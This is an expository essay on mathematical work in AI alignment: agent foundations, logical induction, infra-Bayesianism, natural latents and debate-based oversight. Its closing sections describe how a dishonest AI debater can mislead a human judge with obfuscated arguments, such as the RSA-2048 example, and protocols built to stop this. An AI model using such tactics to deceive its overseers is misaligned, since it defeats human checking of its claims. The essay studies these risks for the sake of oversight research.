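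It is also unclear what the end of this period would look like. In a dialogue about paradigms with Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, Elizabeth looked for a single solution to problems that had seemed unrelated, as when Newton explained both falling apples and the Moon's orbit. Altair expected that someone would publish a framework and everyone would agree that it had captured the idea. He acknowledged that people can feel less confused even when their beliefs make no sense. Asked whether agent foundations was already reducing anyone's confusion, he said no. Soares was more positive in 2018, when he called logical induction an interesting hint about why people say "probably" in mathematics.

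### Neither mathematics nor ordinary science

Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) argues that his field fits neither the usual pattern of mathematics nor that of science. This affects how anyone could check its research. Altair's definitions have to fit real agents, while a mathematician may study any consistent set of axioms. Scientists usually test their theories by experiment, but Altair spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt that he needed an experiment.

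He gave two reasons. First, the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build as a test, and in his view existing AI models don't show the behaviour he is studying. Second, he thinks researchers already have the information they need. Physicists observe events and look for the laws behind them, whereas AI researchers already know the laws, such as the rules of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to work out what will happen. They also know a lot about agents from decades of living among people.

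One commenter on *Agent foundations* replied that humans and present AI systems are both partly agents and that researchers can test theories on them now. If a theory didn't apply to either, there would be little reason to trust it about more powerful machines. This is a good objection. Richens and colleagues ran this kind of experiment when they tested their world-model theorem on a small simulated agent. Such experiments can't settle what a superintelligent machine would do, but they can show that a definition gives absurd results in simple cases.

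Altair also cited cosmologists and nuclear physicists as precedents, but both groups had plenty of data. Cosmologists couldn't intervene in the universe's early history, but they worked it out using measurements of the light of distant galaxies and the radiation left over from the early universe. Nuclear physicists' first chain reactions and explosions went mostly as planned, but they had measured how neutrons interact with uranium before they built a reactor. Altair's better precedents come from the theory of computation.

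### Four historical precedents

Soares compared deconfusion to the work of Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell. Faraday discovered many electromagnetic effects through an intuition that he could convey only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Maxwell later expressed it in a few equations that others could build on. The equations also predicted electromagnetic waves, which Heinrich Hertz produced in the late 1880s. Maxwell introduced new physical ideas, but he took much of his mathematics from theories of heat and fluid flow, and he had decades of experiments to work from. Alignment theorists have no comparable body of experiments to formalize, so this example supports borrowing more than inventing.

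Cantor did invent new objects. He defined two collections as equal in size if their members can be paired off. Pairing 1 with 9, 2 with 10, and so on matches all the counting numbers with those above eight, so putting the first eight back doesn't make the collection any larger. Soares's childhood question about subtraction has no single answer, because removing the even numbers from the counting numbers leaves infinitely many, while removing every number above eight leaves only eight. Cantor needed no experiments, though he came to infinite sets through a problem in existing mathematics about sums of waves. Early set theory also contained contradictions, including one Bertrand Russell found in 1901, and mathematicians had to introduce new axioms to remove them.

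Alan Turing's work on computation is the closest precedent for what agent foundations hopes to do. As Altair recounts, mathematicians in the early twentieth century shared an intuitive idea of an "effective method", a calculation that someone could carry out, and proposed several definitions of it. In 1936 Turing defined it using an imaginary machine that follows simple rules. His colleagues found this definition convincing, and they later proved that the rival definitions were either equivalent to his or narrower. They needed no experiment to settle on Turing's definition, and it turned out to apply to real computers.

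However, Turing started from a better position than alignment theorists. His 1936 paper addressed David Hilbert's precise question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide every statement of formal logic, although Altair presents him as trying to help people build better computers. Mathematicians also agreed on many examples of effective methods, such as long division, so they could reject any definition that left one out. People agree much less about which things are agents. A person is one, but a thermostat, a company or a trained network might or might not be.

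Altair's other example is Claude Shannon, who derived his measure of information from a few intuitive requirements. One of them is that splitting a choice into stages should leave the total uncertainty unchanged. For example, three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 have an entropy of 1.46 bits. The same choice can be made in two stages. A fair coin toss, which has an entropy of 1 bit, decides whether the first outcome occurs. Half the time it doesn't, and a second choice decides between the other two at odds of two to one, which has an entropy of 0.92 bits. The total is $1 + 0.92/2 = 1.46$. Apart from the choice of unit, only Shannon's formula satisfies this requirement and two milder ones. But he built it from ordinary probability theory, and he worked at Bell Labs, whose engineers had long experience of telegraphs and telephones. Two of them, Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley,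 had already proposed logarithmic measures in the 1920s.

Of these people, Cantor and Turing invented the most, and both worked on problems where a proof or a counterexample could expose a bad definition. Maxwell and Shannon studied physical signals, reused more existing mathematics, and could compare their theories with working equipment. Alignment researchers who want to invent new mathematics need definitions that apply to machines nobody has built, and they have fewer agreed examples than Turing had.

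The list also contains only successes. The commenter who asked for experiments argued that people remember the elegant theories that proved useful and forget the rest. In one well-documented failure, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed in 1867 that atoms were knotted vortices in the ether, the substance that physicists then thought filled space. This led Peter Guthrie Tait to spend years classifying knots. His tables helped found knot theory, but the theory of atoms was wrong. An alignment theorist could likewise prove interesting theorems that have little to do with AI.

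Another commenter replied that most experiments are also forgotten, and that first-principles thinking has produced some of the most valuable ideas in science, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that genes are stored in an irregular crystal. A low success rate doesn't rule out trying if one success is valuable enough. The first commenter answered that such ideas succeeded because scientists then tested and corrected them. This is true of Einstein and Schrödinger but less so of Turing, whose definition of computation gained acceptance through argument and proof. The case for new mathematics therefore depends largely on whether agency is as easy to define precisely as computation was.

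### Formalizing too early

Even researchers who want exact definitions disagree about when to write them down. Adam Shimi, who came to alignment from theoretical computer science, warned against haste in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021). A researcher who is tired of vague ideas may make up a definition and start proving things about it. In her relief at doing real mathematics again, she forgets to check that the definition fits the idea she wanted to understand. Her confusion is then built into the definition, where it is harder to notice. Shimi said he had made this mistake himself when he tried to define goal-directedness.

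Suppose a researcher defines a system as goal-directed if its behaviour is optimal for some reward function. Every behaviour is optimal for a reward that is always zero, a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, so even a rock counts as goal-directed. If she excludes that reward, the rock still counts, because its behaviour is optimal for a reward for lying still. She could spend months refining the list of permitted rewards without asking what she wanted the definition for.

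Shimi collected several precautions. Scott Garrabrant, a co-inventor of logical induction, told Shimi that he keeps his own ideas vague until they settle into a final form. Wentworth suggested formalizing a concept for one use at a time, generally covering at least three uses that differ as much as possible, and looking for what they share. Shimi also recommended building toy models that contradict one another, so that nobody can just adopt the first. By contrast, he thought philosophers and most social scientists should build more mathematical models.

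He added that theorists rarely need advanced mathematics to state their definitions. In recent work he admired, Alex Turner used simple symmetries to analyse power-seeking, Wentworth used causal diagrams and basic probability to analyse abstraction, and Garrabrant used set theory and probability to analyse time and causality. Shimi named infra-Bayesianism as a possible exception. If he is right, much of the "new mathematics" in alignment consists of new definitions built from undergraduate mathematics, and inventing formalisms differs less from adapting existing ones than the dispute suggests.

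Later that month, Shimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, wrote that most of the field no longer hoped to formalize all of philosophy and build an aligned machine from the result. One reader replied by defending formalization as a test of understanding. Someone who really understands a concept, the reader argued, should be able to write a program that has the property, even if the program is useless, and someone who can't is probably still confused. Shimi agreed that this should be possible for a fully understood concept. But he pointed out that researchers had made good use of ideas such as deception without defining them exactly, and he didn't want them to dismiss such work as worthless.

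A researcher can follow both pieces of advice if she is willing to throw definitions away. She can write down the faulty definition of goal-directedness and try it on a rock in a few minutes. She then learns that behaviour alone is not enough to define it, which she might not have noticed while the idea was still vague.

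## Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism: two invented formalisms

Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism are the most fully developed formalisms invented for alignment theory. Each starts by dropping an assumption of Bayesian theory that no real machine can satisfy. Logical induction drops the assumption that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs, and infra-Bayesianism drops realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses.

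### Doubt about a calculation

Someone may be unsure what a computer will print because she hasn't seen its input, or because she knows the input and the program but hasn't had time to work out the answer. Bayes' rule covers doubt about the input, but probability theory doesn't allow doubt about the calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of this digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating it.

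Garrabrant and colleagues let a reasoner change the probability of a mathematical statement just by thinking longer. They needed a new standard for judging whether the reasoner's probabilities were reasonable, and they based it on a market.

### The market and its traders

Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every statement. A share pays 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Each trader is a program that must choose its strategy for day $n$ within a time limit polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$ steps. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process releases theorems.

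Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked about 5 dollars. From then on, every share it buys for 50 cents is certain to be worth a dollar, so its profit grows without limit. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose mathematicians prove that at least one of two statements is true, while shares in them sell for 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares in each cost 5 dollars in total and are worth at least 10.

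To make this exact, let $T_i$ be the trader's purchases and sales on day $i$, including the cash it pays or receives. Let a world $\mathbb{W}$ be any way of labelling every statement true or false. The trader exploits the market if its net worth,

$$\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \leq n} T_i\Big),$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound over all days $n$ and all worlds that the theorems released by day $n$ leave open. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

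Statements about the market itself could have broken this scheme. For example, the statement "my price today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders gain by buying it, and false otherwise, so they gain by selling it. Garrabrant and colleagues avoided the paradox by requiring each trader's orders to vary continuously with the price. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price.

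### What the criterion guarantees

Many theorems about logical inductors have the same basic proof. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, a trader that can quickly spot a pattern in mathematics can make money from prices that ignore it. If no efficient trader can profit forever, the prices must come to reflect the pattern.

For example, suppose the price of a statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time, forever. So every price must eventually settle. By similar arguments, the final prices obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at 1 and every contradiction at 0.

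A reasoner could meet this condition by waiting for proofs, but a logical inductor also learns to predict them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general, and each run takes far longer than the one before. Completing the $n$th run would prove that its output is 0, 1 or 2. For large enough $n$, a logical inductor gives this statement a probability near 1 by day $n$, even if the run would take millions of days. Its probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 also add up to about 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

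For a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute, the price settles strictly between 0 and 1. If it fell towards 0, a trader with 1 dollar could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. The trader could keep buying shares forever without spending more than 1 dollar in total, and each share would be worth 1 dollar in some world consistent with the theorems.

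Logical inductors also learn their own current probabilities and come to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. This mattered to MIRI because it had asked in its 2014 agenda how a machine could trust a reasoner similar to itself. Results by Kurt Gödel and other logicians rule out strong forms of self-trust for systems that rely only on proof. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a reasoner that uses probabilities can have a useful form of self-trust.

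*Logical Induction* lists seventeen properties that people had wanted from such a reasoner. Its algorithm has twelve. Only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, are built in, and the paper derives the other ten. One of the missing properties is that a reasoner should become certain of a general law as it sees more and more instances confirmed. No computable reasoner whose beliefs are consistent in the limit can have this property.

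### The price of a far digit of pi

Let the $n$th statement be that the digit of π in position $10^n$ is a 7. The statement is quick to write down, but the known ways of finding that digit take time at least proportional to $10^n$, so an efficient trader cannot compute it on day $n$. Suppose also that no trader can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common than one in ten.

If the reasoner priced these statements at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share in each. After a thousand sales, it would have collected 150 dollars and paid out about 100. If the price were 5 cents, the trader could buy instead, paying 50 dollars and collecting about 100. It can limit its risk by waiting for earlier bets to settle before placing new ones. If the reasoner kept making either mistake, the trader could profit forever, so the price of the $n$th statement on day $n$ must approach 10 cents as $n$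 grows.

The price of each of these statements changes again when the deductive process reaches its digit. If the digit is a 7, the share is certain to pay a dollar, and a trader could gain 90 cents on every share the reasoner still sold for 10 cents. The price therefore rises to a dollar. If the digit is anything else, the price falls to zero.

### The running-time problem

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists by describing one. Their algorithm lists every efficient trader, gives each a budget, and combines them into a single large trader. The $k$th trader, with a budget of $b$ dollars, has weight $2^{-k-b}$. On day $n$, the algorithm searches possible lists of prices for one at which the large trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. Since $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \cdots = 1$, the large trader can never gain more than a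 dollar in total, so none of its members can exploit the market.

The search is impractically slow. If the day's trades involve 40 statements, the algorithm has to consider $2^{40}$ possible worlds, more than a trillion, for each list of prices it tries. Even if each statement had only ten possible prices, there would be $10^{40}$ lists.

Even with a fast computer, the reasoner may take very many days to learn. The large trader gains at most 1 dollar, and its other members can lose at most 2 dollars between them, after weighting, so the proof allows trader $k$ to win up to $3 \times 2^{k+b}$ dollars. For the twentieth trader, with a budget of 1 dollar, this is about 6.3 million dollars. If that trader earns a cent a day from some error in the prices, the error could last for more than 600 million days.

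The theorems also guarantee nothing about any particular day. If someone set every price to zero on day 23, the reasoner would still count as a logical inductor, because the criterion concerns only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and add that it has no way to choose which questions to work on.

Logical induction has mainly been used in further theory. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer adapted the approach to decisions. Their agent keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about which choices bring high rewards and follows those whose predicted rewards materialize. UK AISI has suggested a substitute for exact Bayesian answers that, like logical induction, weakens an old standard by limiting the computing power of whoever checks that it is met.

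### Planning for the worst distribution in a set

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in a series of online posts in 2020, is a theory of both learning and choice. They designed it for agents whose hypotheses cannot include a full description of the world.

Other agents are one reason such a description is out of reach. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, consider two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns to do well against every strategy in the class may fall outside the class, and if Alice adopts one that does, Bob's assumption about her is false.

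An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes the world only in part, as a set of probability distributions, without specifying which is correct. Philosophers and statisticians call such a set a credal set when it is closed and convex (any weighted average of its members also belongs to it). The agent values each option by its lowest expected payoff across the distributions in the set, and chooses the option with the highest value.

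Suppose a coin lands heads with probability between 0.4 and 0.7. A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.4 to the agent, and a bet that pays 1 on tails is worth 0.3. The agent therefore prefers the bet on heads to a sure payment of 0.35, and prefers that payment to the bet on tails.

A Bayesian who put the chance of heads at 0.66 would agree with all of this. But the infra-Bayesian agent also prefers a sure 0.45 to either bet. No Bayesian could have that preference, because the probabilities of heads and tails add up to 1, so at least one of the bets is worth 0.5 or more. The infra-Bayesian agent also gains by hedging. If it tosses a separate fair coin to decide which side to bet on, it wins half the time whatever the first coin's bias, so this plan is worth 0.5.

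### Updating without abandoning the plan

Reasoning with a set of probabilities becomes harder when new evidence arrives. For example, suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. Otherwise, the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and bets on red or black, winning 1 if it is right.

Before the draw, the agent should plan to bet on black, because it will then win if the ball is black or yellow, which has a probability of 2/3 whatever the mixture. If it plans to bet on red, its chance of winning may be as low as 1/3, since there may be no yellow balls. Now suppose the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. Black now has a worst-case value of 0, because there may be no black balls, while red is still worth at least 1/3. The agent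 therefore switches to red, even though planning to bet on black was the better choice before the draw.

Kosoy and Appel's theory prevents this by keeping track of what the agent would have won in the cases that didn't happen. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain the method for simple problems. Each member of the set is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ a scale factor and $b$ an added constant. It assigns a payoff $f$ the value $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. When the agent observes an event $L$, the pair becomes

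$$(\lambda\mu L,\; b + \lambda\mu((1-L)g)).$$

Here $\mu L$ is $\mu$ restricted to the cases in which $L$ happens, and $\mu((1-L)g)$ is the expected payoff from the other cases, where $g$ is the payoff in each case.

Let $x$ be the fraction of balls in the urn that are black. The yellow balls contribute $2/3 - x$ to the constant. A bet on red is now worth $1/3 + 2/3 - x = 1 - x$, which is 1/3 at worst. A bet on black is worth $x + 2/3 - x = 2/3$. The agent therefore bets on black, as planned.

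The full theory adds two features to a plain credal set. An agent can average over some hypotheses, using ordinary prior probabilities, while preparing for the worst among others, and the environment can respond to the agent's whole policy as well as to its individual actions. If every set has a single member, the update rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, is an example of such an environment. In Aryal and colleagues' version, an agent may take only a closed box or both that box and an open one containing 1 dollar. The closed box contains 10 dollars if a predictor expected the agent to leave the open one, and is otherwise empty. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking only the closed box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $11 - 10\alpha$, so the agent should leave the open box if $\alpha$ is above 0.55.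 The infra-Bayesian agent did this. But Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no set of probabilities to guard against. It succeeded because they let the value of a policy depend on the prediction.

### A first working agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they present as the first working infra-Bayesian learner. In their main learning experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two options. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the option more likely to give the reward also had a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse case, safe or risky, while Bayesian agents started with a prior probability that the world was risky.

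| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 0.4 |

Regret is how much less reward an agent is expected to get than the best policy for the true world. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that the Bayesian with the wrong prior suffered, but its caution led to high regret when the world was nearly always safe. However, the experiment doesn't test the problem that motivated the theory, because even the Bayesian with the wrong prior gave the risky world a probability of 1%. The truth was therefore among its hypotheses, so realizability held.

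Nobody has yet shown how to apply this to a large network. In the 2025 discussion where Kosoy argued for completing the theory of agents first, another researcher predicted that a version able to compete with language models would look like an adjustment to their training. Such an adjustment might keep the pessimism but fewer of the theorems. Kosoy replied that she does not usually see safer language-model agents as a viable route to aligned AI. Her preferred plan, Physicalist Superimitation, relies on an infra-Bayesian account of agents embedded in the physical world.

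### Regret bounds since 2024

The theory's clearest recent progress concerns bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", and sees what each choice brings. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), every arm has an unknown credal set, and an adversary picks a distribution from that set each time the learner chooses the arm. Let $V^*$ be the best worst-case value among the arms. Over $T$ rounds with rewards $r_t$, the learner's regret is

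$$R_T = T V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

This definition sets a lower target than the usual one. Suppose the arms are bets on heads and tails and the true hypothesis allows heads a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. Then $V^* = 0.4$. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a learner that earns 0.4 a round has no regret, although it could have earned 0.7. In return, the guarantee holds even if the coin's bias changes every round within the permitted range.

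Kosoy proved that, for a broad class of these problems, a learner can keep its regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 a round. Her result did not guarantee that a computer could choose the arms in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak proved such a guarantee for a special case, in which unknown linear equations link each arm to the average outcomes it allows. For example, the equations might fix the sum of two outcomes and let the adversary choose how to divide it. Their learner runs in polynomial time and still keeps regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can do much better, because these problems include ordinary linear bandits, where regret must also grow at about that rate.

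A simplified version of such a learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible, picks the arm with the best worst case in that region, and plays it for $n$ rounds. If the average outcome over those rounds falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region. The adversary can cause only about $\log n$ enlargements, so the blocks of rounds that lead to them add roughly $n$ to the regret, ignoring logarithms. In the other blocks, random noise adds about $1/\sqrt{n}$ per round, or $T/\sqrt{n}$ over all $T$ rounds. The two amounts are equal when $n = T^{2/3}$, which gives a regret of about 10,000 over a million rounds. The learner may never find all the equations, but it doesn't need information about outcomes that the adversary never uses.

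Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several small generalizations are NP-hard, so computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for them. Dropping realizability therefore doesn't remove the computational barriers that a Bayesian faces. Bandits are also far simpler than the situations that worry alignment researchers, because an action in a bandit problem can't permanently change which choices are available later. Kosoy and Pathak describe their result as a small step.

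### How much was new

Garrabrant and colleagues list many forerunners. I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that probability theory requires a reasoner to know all of logic. In 1967 Leonard Savage discussed how to bet on distant digits of π, and Ian Hacking proposed weaker forms of the Dutch book standard for people who haven't worked out every consequence of their beliefs. Ellery Eells explained in 1990 that the original standard is too strict because a bookmaker who knows just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can win money for certain.

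Computer scientists supplied other parts. Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock had used a betting market as a learning algorithm in 2012. In 2005 Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer had used a similar continuity argument to find forecasts that a given betting strategy cannot beat. Garrabrant and colleagues combined these ideas, limited the bookmakers to polynomial time, let them bet on every statement of a formal language, and showed that many properties followed. Researchers in the older fields had the parts and could probably have done this, but a group worried about self-trusting machines assembled the theory, half a century after philosophers began asking for one.

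Infra-Bayesianism draws even more on earlier work. Kosoy and Pathak credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with the term "credal set" and the statistician Peter Walley with a general theory of such sets. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the standard justification for the worst-case rule, which they called maxmin expected utility. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms behaves as if she had a set of probability distributions and judged each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. One axiom is that she never dislikes hedging between two gambles she values equally. Engineers were using the worst-case rule in Markov decision processes by 2005.

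Gilboa and Schmeidler had also anticipated the way infra-Bayesian agents update. In 1993 they studied rules for comparing two options after an event by fixing the payoff each would have had if the event hadn't happened. The added constant does this for the agent with the urn. Kosoy and Appel's main contributions were to build a general mathematics of these objects, allow for environments that respond to a policy, and ask how an agent could learn which set is correct. Others had similar ideas here too. Kosoy and Pathak cite work by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David in which a hypothesis gives a set of acceptable labels instead of a single one. Learning theorists might well have reached the recent regret bounds without any interest in alignment.

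### Factored spaces and natural latents

Scott Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets in 2021 as an alternative to Pearl's causal graphs. Pearl's method starts from a given list of variables, while Garrabrant starts from a set of possible worlds and looks for independent coordinates that together identify each world. The history of a variable is the smallest set of coordinates that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is part, but not all, of the other's.

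For example, suppose $X$ is 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, and $Y$ matches $X$ 90% of the time, whatever $X$ is. Let $Z$ record whether $X$ and $Y$ differ. $Z$ is independent of $X$ but not of $Y$, since $X$ and $Y$ differ about 21% of the time when $Y$ is 1 and about 5% of the time when $Y$ is 0. $X$ and $Z$ can therefore serve as the coordinates. The history of $X$ contains only $X$, while the history of $Y$ contains both $X$ and $Z$, so $X$ comes before $Y$. In a causal graph containing only $X$ and $Y$, an arrow in either direction would fit the data equally well.

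The inference assumes that the independence of $X$ and $Z$ is not a coincidence. Statisticians had been using a similar clue since about 2009, in models where the noise in an effect is independent of its cause. In 2024 Garrabrant and several colleagues extended his theory to factored space models, which can represent variables that are exact functions of others. Causal graphs handle such variables badly. For example, an object's position is a function of the pixels in its picture.

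John Wentworth and David Lorell developed natural latents to study when two minds with different concepts can understand each other. A latent is a variable that someone uses to explain their observations. It is natural if the observations are independent once its value is known, and if anyone can work out its value from any part of them. The bias of a coin approximately meets both conditions for 2,000 tosses. The tosses are independent given the bias, and either half reveals it to within about 0.03.

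Natural latents translate between agents because two natural latents for the same observations determine each other. Suppose Alice and Bob explain the same two observations with different latents. The observations are independent given Alice's latent, and Bob's latent can be worked out from either observation alone. A quantity that can be worked out from either of two independent variables alone must be constant, so Bob's latent is fixed once Alice's is known. If both latents are natural, the argument also works in reverse.

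According to *Natural Latents* (2025), people could therefore use words for natural latents and be sure that a translation exists, though they would still have to find it. A scientist could likewise expect such a concept to survive a change of theory. The paper also suggests that systems with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that carry everything one observation reveals about another.

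All this depends on natural latents existing, and often they don't. Information theorists had studied both halves of the definition in the 1970s. Péter Gács and János Körner examined the largest variable that two people can each compute from their own signal, and Aaron Wyner examined the least information that makes the two signals independent. These amounts differ for most pairs of signals, and when they do, no exact natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell therefore also proved approximate versions of their theorems, which they would need for systems as noisy as a trained network.

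## Mathematics borrowed from outside AI

Some researchers think that other fields have already developed much of the mathematics alignment needs. General relativity is a well-known precedent. When Albert Einstein wanted to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time, his friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to the geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had begun in 1854. Einstein still needed about three years to find the equations that connect curvature to matter.

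UK AISI's alignment team expects that many gaps in current safety arguments will turn out to be well-defined problems in existing fields, several of which the Alignment Project now funds. Most of these problems are independent, and the team thinks there are already enough to occupy ten times as many theorists. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, brings together members of that team and the research group Timaeus. Its founders want to borrow from several fields at once, because partial success in one may fill a gap in another. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has awarded Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs.

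### Debate and interactive proofs

Since 1985 computer scientists have studied how someone with little computing power can check the claims of someone with much more. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier, whose questions almost always expose a false claim. Adi Shamir proved in a 1992 paper that a verifier working in polynomial time can check answers to any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

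Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, cast AI systems as provers and a person as the verifier. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and the person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. In the researchers' analogy, a person who answers questions alone can handle the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. If a system proposes answers for her to check, she can handle NP. Each further turn extends her reach, and a debate with polynomially many turns decides whether

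$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

is true. Here $q$ is the question, $H$ is the person's judgement, and two debaters, Alice and Bob, choose the statements $x_0, x_1, x_2$ and so on in turn. Every problem in PSPACE can take this form, so optimal debaters could settle any of them in front of a polynomial-time judge.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when the true count is 78,498. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to test that number and check some sums, instead of testing a million numbers.

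Shamir's theorem is more famous than the debate theorem and needs only one prover, but it does not suit problems that depend on human judgment. Its proof turns a logical problem into equations between polynomials, which the verifier tests at points that mean nothing in the original problem. If $x = 1$ means that a contract has an arbitration clause and $x = 0$ means that it doesn't, a person can judge the contract in either case, but not when $x = 7$. Complexity theorists say that such a proof does not "relativize", meaning that it fails when the problem includes questions to a black box. The debate theorem uses two provers and does relativize. Its mathematics was also old, since Ashok Chandra and colleagues had studied similar contests under another name in 1981.

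Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only". They wrote that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie is an empirical question. In their small experiment, two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels to a judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Elizabeth Barnes then tested debate at OpenAI with people, who argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports that the researchers found rules that dealt with evasive and ambiguous debaters, but could not stop a dishonest debater from building a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

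The simplest illustration of these "obfuscated arguments" uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. A quick test convinces the honest debater that factors exist, but he would have to find one to say which claim is false. He can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

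This problem does not arise in the theorem because the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters work in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, so most of the gain from having a debate disappears. MA is a class in which one prover writes out a proof and a verifier checks it using random choices.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the trick in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) by making the debater write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. The honest side then needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, and the person judges a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. But as Brown-Cohen and Irving explain in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the full argument can be too long for an AI system to produce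 even when its own reasoning was short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's role. Alice still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob now gives each one a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a person judges the last one. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can be certain that the whole claim is false while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so he is off by only 0.1, and after another such split by 0.01. Alice's reward depends on the size of his errors, so she earns very little. In general, Bob can find probabilities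 that Alice cannot tell from the truth, without using too much more computation than she does.

Bob can also defeat an honest but delicate argument by doubting every part of it a little. The protocol therefore accepts a true claim only if Alice can find a stable argument for it. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong. If ten subclaims must all be true, $\rho$ is 10. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug support it, the claim that most studies do has $\rho = 4$ however many studies there are, because a quarter of the favourable ones would have to be wrong to overturn the claim.

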